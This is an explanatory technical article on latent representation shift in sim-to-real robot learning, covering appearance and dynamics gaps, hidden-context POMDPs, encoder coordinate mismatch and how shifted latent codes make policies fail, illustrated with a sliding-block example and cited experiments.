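# Latent representation shift between simulated and real observations

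## How can the same observation mean different things in simulation and in reality?

Latent representation shift is a problem in robot learning, where engineers often train a robot's control program partly or wholly in a simulator and then run it on a physical robot. A neural network in the program compresses each sensor reading into a vector of numbers, called the latent code, and computes the robot's next action from it. If simulated and real readings receive codes that lie far apart, the part of the network that computes actions has to work with inputs unlike those it was trained on, and the robot may fail at a task it performed well in simulation. This distance is an error to remove when it arises because simulated images look different from camera images. But it can also arise because the simulated and real worlds behave differently while looking the same, and then it may be information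 the robot needs.

### From sensor reading to action

An observation is what a robot's sensors report at one moment, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, describe the policy as two functions applied in sequence. An encoder f maps the observation o to a latent code z = f(o), and a second network, the policy head, maps z to an action a. Some encoders take a short history of observations instead of a single one. The code is a bottleneck in both cases, because information the encoder leaves out of it cannot influence the action.

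The motors then carry out the action, the world changes, and the sensors deliver a new observation. Each observation is only partial evidence about the scene. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image that shows an object's shape but leaves its mass and friction uncertain; a small push can provide information about both, because they affect how the object responds.

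Simulation is the source domain, and reality is the target domain. Latent shift is the difference between the latent codes in the two domains for the same or nearly the same observation, or for the same physical situation. Comparing by observation can give a different result from comparing by physical situation, because one situation may produce two quite different images, and one image may fit two different situations.

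### Why policies learn from simulated data

The two main ways to train a policy are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the robot receives a numerical reward after each action, and the training procedure adjusts the network to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. In imitation learning, the network learns from demonstrations, often recorded while a person steers the robot. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats each pair of observation and demonstrated action as a training example and makes the demonstrated action more probable given the observation. As *LeRobot* (2026) notes, this approach reduces the risks of exploration, and the engineer does not have to design a reward. However, small errors accumulate and carry the robot into states that the demonstrations never covered, a problem that *Principles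 of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls covariate shift.

Both methods need a lot of data, and real data is slow to collect. Attempts on a physical robot take up equipment and human time, and a failed one may break something. A simulator avoids most of this. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, note that current simulators run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time. Simulation can also increase the number of demonstrations. For each task, Lei and colleagues started with 50 human demonstrations and used MimicGen, which cuts demonstrations into segments and recombines them, to produce about 3,000 simulated trajectories.

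A team with plenty of simulated data and a little real data can train one policy on both together, which is co-training. The quantity to minimise is a weighted sum,

L = w · L_real + (1 − w) · L_sim,

where L_real and L_sim are the average errors on real and simulated examples, and the mixing ratio w is the weight of the real data. (Some papers, *HyperSim* (2026) among them, write α for the weight of the simulated data, so that α = 1 − w.) At w = 0 the policy learns from simulation alone.

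The ratio of real to simulated data in training matters a good deal. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, used 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations to teach a humanoid robot to move a cup. Success was highest, at 95%, when the real share was w = 0.01. Equal weights did worse, and cutting the real share further, to 0.005 and 0.001, lowered success to as little as 60%. Across six tasks on two robots, policies trained on real data alone succeeded 45.3% of the time on average, against 83.2% for policies co-trained with all the available simulated data. The simulated data therefore helped even though the simulations differed from reality in both looks and physics. However, most of the tasks were pick-and-place, where a moderate error in friction may seldom change what the robot should do.

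### What an observation means to a policy

For a policy, the meaning of an observation is which states come next under each possible action, what rewards they bring, and therefore which action is right. Two observations can agree in every pixel and still differ in meaning, even within a single domain. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) includes a test in which a robot arm pushes an object that may be hidden behind a screen. The same image with depth can precede a push that touches the object, one that misses it, or one that moves it out of sight to a position from which the robot can still recover it. Another test uses a maze whose corridors look nearly identical but require different turns.

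Moving between simulation and reality adds two further sources of trouble, and the rest of the subject depends on keeping them apart.

The *appearance gap* exists when the same physical situation produces different observations in simulation and in reality. For a cup in the same position, the rendered image has cleaner edges, different shadows and no lens distortion. Depth cameras and touch sensors also have appearance gaps. A real depth camera returns patches of missing data around the edges of objects, while many simulators return a perfect depth map with a little random noise added.

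The *dynamics gap* exists when the same observation and action lead to different outcomes. *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator* (2025) traces it to mismatched physical properties of objects and motors and to effects that simulators handle badly, such as friction and backlash (the small play between gear teeth). Contact is particularly difficult because real materials deform under pressure and alternate between sticking and slipping, while simulators, to stay fast, often reduce contact to single points or model it with idealised springs. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) warns that simulated trajectories can therefore be "visually plausible but dynamically inconsistent with real execution". The battery can also cause a dynamics gap, because the motors' maximum torque drops with its voltage. Two robots with identical joint angles and commands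 may therefore move differently, and few simulators model this effect.

Aljalbout and colleagues define both gaps as averages. Write s for the state of the robot and its surroundings, T(· | s, a) for the probabilities of the next state after action a, O(· | s) for the probabilities of the observations that state s produces, and D for any measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Then

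G_dyn = average over real (s, a) of D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ),

G_perc = average over real s of D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ).

The perception gap defined by Aljalbout and colleagues, G_perc, is the appearance gap. Both averages cover only situations that occur in reality, so even large simulator errors in situations the real robot never meets don't add to either one. They also distinguish these quantities from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality. Either gap can be large while the performance gap stays small, provided the policy tolerates the difference.

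In practice the two gaps usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. Lei and colleagues therefore replaced reality with a second simulator and tested three settings. They changed only the visual appearance in the first, changed the objects' mass, friction and size but kept the appearance similar in the second, and changed both in the third.

### A sliding block

A small example shows how much a dynamics gap can matter with no appearance gap at all. A block slides across a table at 1 m/s towards an edge 0.3 m away. A tracking system reports its position and speed, and a robot arm beside the table can either leave the block alone or reach over and catch it. Friction slows the block at the constant rate μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². From speed v it therefore comes to rest after the distance

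d = v² / (2μg).

The arm should respond differently to the same reading, a block moving at 1 m/s at 0.3 m from the edge, if friction differs between the simulator and reality. Suppose the simulator sets μ to 0.5. The block stops after about 0.10 m, and the arm should stay where it is. If the real table is smoother and μ is 0.1, the stopping distance is about 0.51 m. The block then reaches the edge after roughly 0.37 seconds, still moving at 0.64 m/s, and falls unless the arm catches it.

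Not every error in friction, or in dynamics more generally, changes the right action. With μ = 0.4, the block would stop after 0.13 m, so the next states would differ slightly from the simulator's, but the right action would be the same. For this reading, the right action changes only if μ is below about 0.17.

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, call the harmful case task aliasing and give a lower bound on the loss it causes. Suppose that in a given state, action a₁ is better than a₂ by at least δ in one environment, and a₂ is better than a₁ by at least δ in the other, with δ measured in expected future reward. A policy that receives only the state must choose a₁ with the same probability p in both environments. Its expected loss compared with the better action is at least (1 − p)δ in the first environment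 and at least pδ in the second. These two bounds sum to δ, so the larger is at least δ/2 for any p. More training data does not reduce the loss, because the policy lacks the input that would distinguish the environments.

Suppose a catch carries a penalty of 1 point for lost time and a fall carries a penalty of 10. A policy that cannot detect the friction minimizes its worst-case average loss, measured against the best action for each table, by catching 90% of the time. On the rough table, it makes a needless catch 90% of the time, for an average loss of 0.9 points. On the smooth table, it lets the block fall 10% of the time, and each fall is 9 points worse than a catch, so the average loss is again 0.9. This assumes that only these two actions are available. A third action that had a small penalty and worked on both tables, such as raising a rail along the edge, could make the friction irrelevant.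 For this reason, a single cautious policy can sometimes cope with a dynamics gap, depending on the task.

### Two complete worlds, one incomplete one

In the simulator, position and speed determine what happens next, and the same is true on the real table. Each world on its own is therefore a Markov decision process (MDP), meaning that, given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to a prediction of the next state and reward. This property is lost when the two worlds are combined, because the same position, speed and action can lead to different results in each, and the policy lacks the information to tell which world it is in.

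Suppose the policy is equally likely to be running in either world and sees the reading of 1 m/s at 0.3 m. From this reading alone, an uncaught block has an even chance of falling. A tenth of a second earlier, the block was moving at about 1.49 m/s if μ is 0.5, or about 1.10 m/s if μ is 0.1, so knowing that earlier speed is enough to tell whether it will fall. Past observations cannot improve the prediction in an MDP, but they do here, so the combined process is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state contains something that the observation omits. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) maps simulated and real observations into one shared latent space to study the gap between the two worlds, and describes a state in either environment as merely an observation in the joint one.

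The missing part is the hidden context, a factor that affects outcomes but does not appear in the observation. Adding this factor, e, to the state s gives an enlarged state [s; e] that restores full information. For the block, s is position and speed, and e is the friction coefficient μ. The block stops from the state (0.3 m, 1 m/s, 0.5) and falls from the state (0.3 m, 1 m/s, 0.1), and no earlier observation would improve either prediction. With e included, the dynamics gap becomes a difference in the value of one variable, since both tables obey the same law, d = v²/(2μg).

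The idea predates the current work on robot codes. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, described families of tasks that share their structure but differ in a few hidden parameters, such as the length of a bat or the amount of liquid in a cup. They write the dynamics as T(s′ | s, a, θ), where θ stands for these parameters. The task is an ordinary MDP for any fixed θ, while the family as a whole is a POMDP whose hidden state is θ. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) makes the same split between a context that stays constant during an episode and a sub-state that may vary.

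Assuming that the context e stays constant within an episode makes it much easier to infer, because every observation gives information about the same unknown value. The assumption holds well enough for one slide of one block. Over weeks of use, however, joints wear and motors behave differently as they heat up, so an estimate of e made at the start will go out of date.

The crudest choice for e is a single bit that marks the world as simulation or reality. With two fixed worlds, this bit restores full information, even where the simulator's contact model has errors that no friction value could correct. But it is of little help with a third table. A physical quantity such as μ carries over to new surfaces, provided that the simulator's laws are roughly right and only its parameters are off. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) relies on this assumption when it gives the policy an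 estimated context that represents properties such as mass and friction.

### When two codes should be close

Latent codes should reflect what observations mean, so a simulated and a real observation should have similar codes if they have similar consequences, whether or not they look alike. Their appearance can be similar or different, and so can their consequences, which gives four cases.

| Simulated and real observations | Meaning | Example | Should the codes be close? |
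|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | Same | Same position and speed, μ = 0.5 on both tables | Yes. A distance here is an error. |
| Alike | Different | Same position and speed, μ = 0.5 in simulation and 0.1 in reality | No. The distance carries the friction. |
| Unlike | Same | A rendered image and a photograph of the same block, with equal friction | Yes. A distance here reflects only appearance. |
| Unlike | Different | A rendered block sliding towards the edge and a photographed block at rest in mid-table | No. The policy head needs to tell them apart. |

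An engineer cannot tell which row applies from the distance between two codes alone. When a simulated and a real code lie far apart, the cause may be shadows, and the engineer should then remove the distance. But the cause may also be friction, and removing the distance then brings back the loss that Han and Feng derived.

Two codes can also be close in one part and different in another. If the code has the form [s; e], where s holds position and speed and e holds friction, the two blocks in the second row can match in s and differ in e. The policy head can then reuse what it learned in simulation about where blocks are and how to reach them, and still adapt its decision to the friction. A fixed encoder returns the same output for the same input, so it needs more than the present reading to produce different codes for the two blocks. The extra input could be a few past observations or a domain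 label. Alternatively, simulation and reality can have separate encoders.

How finely the code should separate meanings depends on its use. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested their method on cartpole, a standard task of moving a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and varied the pole's mass and length. These changes altered the motion but not the best policy, which was still to move the cart left if the pole fell to the left. A code used only to choose actions can therefore ignore the difference between a long pole and a short one, but a code that must also predict the pole's next position has to encode that difference.

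## Why would an encoder place nearly identical observations far apart?

An encoder can give two identical observations distant codes because a network has to predict what happens next from those codes. The codes can also be far apart because separately trained networks use arbitrary coordinates, because a network amplifies small differences in its input, or because the encoder takes past observations into account. Only part of the resulting distance reflects physics.

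### One model that predicts two worlds

Lin and Sun train one encoder for simulation, another for reality, and a single latent dynamics model for both. This model takes an encoder's output, or code, and an action, and predicts the outcome. Suppose an observation o and an action a occur in both worlds but lead to different outcomes. If both encoders gave o the same code, the model would make the same prediction for both worlds and be wrong in at least one. Lin and Sun therefore want the codes to differ here. Their example is a robot that gets the same sensor readings when walking on snow and on dry ground, although the friction differs.

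How far apart the codes must lie depends on how different the outcomes are. A common measure is the total variation (TV) distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions agree and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Write P_sim and P_real for the distributions of outcomes after o and a, z_sim and z_real for the two codes of o, and Q(z) for the model's prediction from code z and action a. Suppose that

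TV(Q(z_sim), P_sim) ≤ ε_sim,

TV(Q(z_real), P_real) ≤ ε_real,

TV(Q(z), Q(z′)) ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖ for any two codes z and z′.

The first two lines limit the model's errors, and the third means that its prediction changes by at most L per unit of code distance. Like an ordinary distance, TV obeys the triangle inequality: going from P_sim to P_real by way of the two predictions is at least as long as going directly. Hence

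TV(P_sim, P_real) ≤ ε_sim + L · ‖z_sim − z_real‖ + ε_real,

and therefore

‖z_sim − z_real‖ ≥ (TV(P_sim, P_real) − ε_sim − ε_real) / L.

For the sliding block, suppose the model predicts only the position a tenth of a second later. Starting at 1 m/s, the block travels about 7.5 cm if μ is 0.5 and about 9.5 cm if μ is 0.1. If measurement noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm blurs both positions, the TV distance between the outcomes is about 0.3. With errors of 0.05 in each world and L = 0.1, the two codes must lie at least (0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05) / 0.1 = 2 units apart, even though the present position and speed are the same.

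A minimum distance of 2 means little on its own. Multiplying every code by ten and adjusting the model to match lowers L to 0.01 and raises the minimum to 20, without changing the model's predictions. An engineer has to compare the distance with a typical distance between codes, such as those for different positions of the block. If the errors were 0.15 in each world, the minimum would be zero, so a poor model can give both worlds the same code.

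The bound depends on differences between outcomes, whether or not they change the right action. Without noise, the TV distance is 1 whenever the next positions differ at all, even for friction values of 0.5 and 0.4, where the right action is the same.

The derivation assumes that the model describes outcomes in the same terms for both worlds, such as centimetres. Lin and Sun give each world its own decoder, a network that turns codes back into observations, so part of the physical difference can move into the decoders. The current reading may then have the same code in both worlds, and the difference appears in the codes of later readings instead.

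The bound sets a minimum distance but no maximum. The block moves the same way wherever it is on the table, so if the real encoder adds 500 to every position and the real decoder subtracts it, the predictions of motion stay just as good. Predictions of reward would suffer, because the reward depends on where the edge is. The required minimum therefore carries information about physics, but any distance beyond it may be an accident of training.

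A model can also avoid the minimum if it has another way to tell the worlds apart. In *World Translation*, Yao, Chang and Chen (2026) gave the decoder the observation and action as well as the code. They compared two simulators with different physical parameters, and in one test external forces pushed on a robot arm. A classifier identified the simulator from the plain codes only 64–67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. From the observation and action alone, it succeeded 79–85% of the time. The controller that collected the data had already reacted to the physics, so its readings and actions revealed the domain, and the decoder needed little of this information from the code. When Yao and colleagues added a training term that rewarded codes that differed by domain and a decoder in which the code adjusts every layer, the classifier's accuracy on the codes rose to about 94%.

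This does not contradict the bound, which concerns an observation and action that are exactly the same in both worlds. For readings that are merely close, a predictor can respond to the small difference between them. If its prediction changes by at most K per unit of difference in the observation, the bound becomes

L · ‖z_sim − z_real‖ + K · ‖o_sim − o_real‖ ≥ TV(P_sim, P_real) − ε_sim − ε_real,

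and a large K can make the first term unnecessary.

### The same code in different coordinates

Two separately trained encoders can give the same observation different codes even if both learned from the same world. Suppose encoder A gives an observation the code (1, 0), and its policy head computes the action as 3 times the first number plus 5 times the second, which is 3. Encoder B has learned the same code turned by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and it gives the observation the code (0, 1). B's policy head uses the weights −5 and 3, so it also returns 3, and the two policies choose the same action for every other observation as well. Yet the two codes are perpendicular and about 1.41 apart, and connecting B's encoder to A's policy head would produce the action 5 instead of 3.

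A latent dynamics model can absorb a rotation R in the same way, by turning the code back, predicting, and turning the result forward again:

F_B(z, a) = R · F_A(R⁻¹z, a),

where F_A and F_B predict the next code. The training loss depends only on what the whole network outputs, so it has no preference between the two versions. Chance events in training, such as the random initial weights, decide which one the network ends up with.

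In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder several times on images of handwritten digits. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. They used a code of only two numbers so that they could plot the results. The digits landed in different places each time, but the distances between them stayed approximately the same, so one run's codes were approximately a rotated or reflected copy of another's.

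Their remedy is to describe each code by its relation to a fixed set of example inputs, the anchors. If z is the code of an observation and z₁, …, z_k are the codes of the anchors from the same encoder, the relative representation is

r = (cos(z, z₁), …, cos(z, z_k)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two codes. Suppose encoder A gives two anchors the codes (1, 1) and (0, 1). The observation at (1, 0) then has the relative representation (0.71, 0). Encoder B places the anchors at (−1, 1) and (−1, 0) and the observation at (0, 1), which again gives (0.71, 0). The cosine ignores rotation, reflection and rescaling. It does not ignore a shift of all codes by the same amount, although, as Moschella and colleagues point out, many networks contain normalisation layers that keep the codes centred.

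They also applied the method to two published collections of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different texts. For about 20,000 shared words, the average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01, about what unrelated directions would give. With 300 anchors, the cosine between the relative representations was 0.86. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the difference in coordinates, and some of the rest presumably reflects real differences between the two models.

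In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) trained policies by reinforcement learning on CarRacing, a driving game seen from above. They split each network into an encoder and a controller, which plays the role of the policy head, then joined the encoder from one run to the controller from another. Both runs used the same green grass and the same task and differed only in the random seed. The joined agents scored 175 on average, with a standard deviation of 304, against 829 for intact agents. Differences in appearance or physics can't explain the loss, because both were the same across runs. When they trained the agents on relative representations, the joined ones scored 781.

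They also plotted codes for red and green grass, which fell into two separate regions. The two encoders came from separate training runs, and the result for green grass alone suggests that a change of seed could have separated the codes without any change in colour, so the plot doesn't establish that colour was the cause. A comparison between a simulation encoder and a real encoder has the same weakness unless the engineer also compares two encoders from the same domain.

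Training an encoder to ignore colour does not make its coordinates match those of other encoders. *R3L* includes agents that saw several background colours during training, and joining their encoders to other controllers gave scores near zero. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) draws the same conclusion from these tests and adds that coordinates drift within a single run of reinforcement learning, because the encoder keeps changing while the controller learns from it. Averaging the anchors' codes over time reduced this drift. With compatible coordinates, engineers can reuse encoders and controllers. Training enough agents to cover every background and task took 13 hours, whereas training every combination would have taken 52.

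Relative representations require the controller to be trained on them from the start. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ordinary encoders and controllers that have already been trained. The method takes pairs of corresponding frames, obtained by recolouring images or by replaying the same actions in two versions of the game, and finds the linear map and offset that best carry one encoder's codes onto the other's. Joined agents with green grass then scored 822, practically the same as intact ones. If such a simple map restores the score, little of the original distance can have carried information that the controller needed. The method worked much less well in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that even a small remaining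 mismatch can send the lander off course and cause a crash.

When such a map aligns simulated and real codes, its offset may remove useful information. Suppose the codes have the form [s; e], where e encodes the table's friction and is 0.5 for every simulated reading and 0.1 for every real one. If an engineer pairs readings with equal position and speed, the best map adds 0.4 to every real e. The codes then match perfectly, so the policy head gets the same input for both tables. Removing a rotation corrects an accident of training, but here the same procedure also removes the information about friction.

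### How a shared encoder enlarges a small difference

If simulation and reality share one fixed encoder, identical observations always get the same code. But simulated and real observations are rarely exactly identical, and the encoder may turn a tiny difference between them into a large difference between their codes.

For a small difference δ between two observations,

f(o + δ) − f(o) ≈ Jδ,

where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at o. The factor by which J lengthens δ is the local gain. In an encoder with many layers, J is the product of the layers' own matrices, so their gains multiply. Ten layers that each enlarge a difference by half turn 0.01 into 0.58. Ten layers that each shrink it by 30% turn 0.01 into 0.0003. One encoder can do both, depending on the direction of δ.

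An encoder with high gain turns small differences between images into large differences in latent space, which is often useful. For example, a gripper 2 mm from a handle looks almost the same as one touching it, but the robot should act differently in each case. High gain becomes a problem when a difference between simulated and real images, such as a softer shadow, happens to lie in a direction that the encoder amplifies.

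Antonova, Maydanskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Analytic Manifold Learning*, measured how evenly an encoder stretches physical differences. For two images x₁ and x₂ with true physical states s₁ and s₂, they computed the distortion

ρ = log( ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ / ‖s₁ − s₂‖ ).

If ρ is the same for all pairs, the encoder only changes the scale. If ρ varies, the encoder stretches some differences more than others. In one test, scanned household objects slid down a slope, and the encoder received only images. The stretching varied less when the codes were made to obey relations that a separate network had learned from simple shapes on a slope, so uneven stretching depends partly on how the encoder is trained. However, ρ cannot directly measure the gap between simulated and real observations. A rendered image and a photograph of the same physical state have no difference in state, so the denominator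 of ρ is zero. For such pairs, the distance between the codes should be compared with the difference between the images.

Lei and colleagues compared simulated and real features at two depths of the encoder. After the visual part, the two sets formed similar shapes. At the encoder's output, which also reflected joint readings, they largely overlapped, at least for some mixing ratios. Later layers can evidently shrink a domain difference as well as enlarge it. The distance between the sets also changed with the mixing ratio, while the two environments and their demonstrations stayed the same, so at least some of the distance came from the training procedure.

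Normalisation layers can amplify small differences between simulated and real images. They subtract a mean from a feature and divide by a standard deviation. For example, a brightness feature might average 0.50 in simulation, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.56 on the real camera, a barely visible difference. If the layer keeps its statistics from simulation, an average simulated image gives 0 and an average real one gives (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.02 = 3, or three standard deviations from the simulated mean.

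Some layers normalize each image using the mean and standard deviation of the batch being processed. Suppose a simulated batch and a real batch have the same standard deviation, but the mean brightness is 0.50 in the simulated batch and three standard deviations higher in the real one. An image with brightness 0.50 then gives 0 in the simulated batch and −3 in the real one, so even two identical images can receive different codes for reasons unrelated to their meaning. This arithmetic shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in an actual policy. Lei and colleagues and Antonova and colleagues did not isolate the effect in their experiments.

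Training can also amplify a difference between simulated and real observations because that difference identifies the domain. In co-training, simulated and real demonstrations sometimes pair similar observations with different actions, so a feature that reveals the domain helps the network choose between those actions. Any regular artefact can reveal the domain, such as unnaturally clean edges, a pattern of camera noise or a small constant error in a joint sensor.

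There is strong evidence that encoders retain some cue of this kind. Lei and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to predict the domain from the encoder's output. It was almost 100% accurate on validation data in every setting, including the one where they changed the physics but kept the appearance similar, even though the codes of the two domains seemed to overlap in plots. This result doesn't show which cue the encoder used. For example, they changed the objects' size along with mass and friction, and size is visible in camera images. Perfect accuracy also doesn't require a large distance, because a classifier can separate two sets of codes with only a thin gap between them.

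Simulated and real observations can differ in recognisable ways even without camera images. The observations of Yao and colleagues contained only the robot's own body readings, and both domains were simulators, but the domain could still be identified from most observation–action pairs. They also tried to translate next observations directly from one simulator to the other, with a second network that judged whether a result looked authentic. Training collapsed at once because the judging network could recognise the domain from the original observation and action, so it gave the translator no useful signal about the next observation.

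Whether such a distance carries information depends on what goes with the cue. A clean edge has no effect on friction, but if every clean-edged image comes from a simulator with μ = 0.5, the edge works like a one-bit domain label. It predicts the friction in those two worlds and can mislead on a third table or under a new lamp. (Whether a policy benefits from such cues overall is a separate question.)

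### Two pasts behind one frame

An encoder that takes a history as input can give the same current frame two different codes without amplification, because the earlier observations differ. If it also receives the block's speed from a tenth of a second earlier, it can compute the friction coefficient μ from the deceleration and output codes that differ only in μ: (0.3, 1.0, 0.5) on the rough table and (0.3, 1.0, 0.1) on the smooth one.

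In practice, some of the distance between codes would come from noise. If each speed reading has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the estimate of μ has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and two slides on the same table will receive slightly different codes. A longer history reduces this error, but it also includes more details that don't affect the future, such as someone switching on a lamp two seconds ago, and an encoder may encode those too.

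Experiments confirm that histories supply information that single frames lack. Antonova and colleagues tested how well a small network could recover the true physical state from the codes of various encoders. Encoders that read single images did well on positions, but those that read sequences of images did considerably better on velocities, which a still image does not show. For the same reason, Ricciardi and colleagues gave their agents four consecutive frames at a time in their 2025 work. Comparing codes frame by frame can therefore mislead, because two agents may see the same picture of the track while one car is speeding up and the other is braking.

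*BIFROST* (2026) is a method for transfer from simulation that uses an encoder to map a whole history to a code. Training brings together the codes of simulated and real histories that have equivalent consequences for behaviour. Two identical frames may therefore have distant codes if the histories leading up to them have different consequences. After training, the encoder stays fixed while a policy learns in simulation from the codes alone.

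A history of observations helps only if the hidden factor has already affected it. In a test by Yao and colleagues that applied external forces of up to 200 newtons to a robot arm, a model given only the present observation and action predicted the next observation with a mean squared error of 0.741. A recurrent model, which also keeps a summary of the past, reduced the error to 0.515. Their own method reached 0.401 by extracting the hidden factor from what happened next in a simulator and translating it to the other domain. A policy choosing its next action cannot use the outcome in this way, so the comparison is not quite equal, but it does show that the recurrent model had not recovered all the useful information. The clearest example of a factor missing from the history is sudden contact. A walking robot without a camera may have the same readings up to the moment it steps on a raised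 block as it would on flat ground. If so, an encoder that depends only on those readings must give both situations the same code until the foot lands.

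## How does a shifted code make a policy fail?

A shifted code makes a policy fail when the policy head turns it into an action that is wrong for the robot's actual situation. Training fits the head only at the codes that occur in the training data. A code from another domain may lie outside the region that those codes occupy, where the training data places no limits on the head's output. It may also lie inside that region, at a place that stands for a different situation, and the head then returns the action that suits the other situation. In both cases the robot ends up somewhere it should not be, and its next observation may resemble the training data even less. (Co-training changes the first case, because the head then learns from the codes of both domains, whether they overlap or lie apart.)

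### A controller with a single number

Suppose a robot is at position x and should reach a target at 0. Each action a moves it by that amount, and the policy head multiplies the code z by −0.5:

x_next = x + a, with a = −0.5z.

In simulation, the encoder returns z = x. The next position is then 0.5x, so the error halves at every step and converges to 0.

If the real encoder adds 0.2 to every code, the next position is 0.5x − 0.1. The robot settles at −0.2, because the code there is 0 and the head no longer moves the robot. Feedback keeps the error from growing. Whether the robot fails depends on the precision the task requires.

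If the real encoder instead reverses the sign, so that z = −x, the next position is 1.5x. Each step multiplies the error by 1.5, so ten steps multiply it by about 58.

The direction of a shift therefore matters more than its size. At x = 0.05, the reversed code is only 0.1 from the correct one, half the error of the constant offset, yet ten steps later the robot is about 2.9 from the target. An encoder that returns z = 3x makes an error of the same size as the reversed one, 2|x|, but the next position is −0.5x, so the robot overshoots the target and still converges. Size also matters, because with z = 5x the robot overshoots so far that each step takes it farther from the target.

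A code with several numbers can also shift without changing the head's output. The policy head in the rotation example has weights 3 and 5, so adding (5, −3) to the code leaves the action unchanged. Adding (0.3, 0.5), a shift one tenth as long, changes the action by 3.4.

The reversed code also shows that a policy can fail on codes that look familiar. Suppose the training codes ranged from −1 to 1. Starting from x = 0.05, the reversed codes stay within this range for seven steps, while the error grows to 0.85. A monitor that checks for unfamiliar codes would raise no alarm during these steps.

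Outside the range, the result depends on how the head happens to extrapolate. These two heads agree at every code up to 1, so training cannot favour either of them:

a = −0.5z,

a = −0.5z + 10 · max(0, z − 1).

The same small offset does almost no harm with the first head but makes the second fail. When the robot is at x = 1, the constant offset gives z = 1.2. The first head then moves the robot to 0.4. The second moves it to 2.4, where the next code is 2.6 and the next action is 14.7, away from the target.

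### Experiments that keep the head fixed

When only the camera moves, any failure must come through the code, because the head gets information about the scene only from the code. A dynamics gap can make a policy fail even though it still responds to each reading in the same way. Lin and Sun trained a policy for a simulated running robot and then increased gravity. The policy's average return, the sum of rewards over an episode, fell from 11,810 to 4,895 at 1.5 times normal gravity and to 1,693 at twice normal gravity. A drop in performance after transfer therefore does not prove that the codes have shifted.

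Isolating the code as the cause requires keeping the head fixed and changing only the codes, which few experiments do. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It used π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which is a policy that computes actions from camera images and a written instruction. The model succeeded 48.5% of the time on simulated manipulation tasks with new camera positions, compared with 93.5% to 96.2% under changes in lighting, texture and image noise.

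Li and colleagues then froze the policy and inserted a correction between the image encoder and the rest of the network. The correction multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers in a visual code by a learned factor and adds a learned offset, using the same factors and offsets for every image. They fitted it on one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint, and success rose to 87.1%. Adjusting the image encoder itself gave 90.8%, slightly more than fine-tuning across the whole policy, which gave 90.3% with about a hundred times as many adjustable parameters. The frozen head could evidently do most of the tasks from the new viewpoints once it received suitable codes.

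A policy can work with codes that differ from those it was trained on. In a two-dimensional plot, the codes from the adjusted encoder lay beside the training codes instead of on top of them. The experiment covers only an appearance gap, and its success rates come from simulation. Li and colleagues also report consistent success on five tasks with a physical arm, but they give no success rates, and that test moved a policy between camera positions, not from simulation to reality.

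They also prove a theorem, though it is weaker evidence than the experiment. If the head's output changes by at most L per unit of code distance, a drift in the codes changes the distribution of actions by at most L times the drift. This bound limits the harm from a small drift but does not imply that a large one is harmful. The theorem also measures drift from the average training code, so replacing every code with that average would reduce the bound to zero, but the robot would act the same way whatever the camera showed.

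Ricciardi and colleagues also keep the controller fixed in their driving-game tests, which join encoders and controllers from separate training runs. Across 24 combinations, with different grass colours, camera distances and driving tasks, the joined agents scored between −49 and 351 on average. Converting the codes raised this to between 626 and 859. Separate training causes some or all of the shift, so these tests do not show that simulated and real images produce such a mismatch.

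Other recent work on camera position supports the same account less directly. *GS-VLA* (2026) leaves the policy frozen and corrects the image before it reaches the encoder, using depth and camera parameters to map most pixels back to the original view. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a policy on pairs of views of the same physical state and requires its action computations to agree. This is a more direct aim than making the codes equal, because some differences between codes don't affect the action. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) compares several encoders and finds that, with the encoder frozen, most of the policies often drop to near-zero success from unseen viewpoints. But each encoder has its own newly trained head, so the comparison does not separate the encoder's effect from the head's.

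### Wrong values

Many reinforcement learning methods train another network, the critic, to estimate the value of an action, which is the expected sum of the rewards that follow it. A finished policy runs without the critic, so wrong values do harm when the robot continues to learn or when it picks actions by comparing their values.

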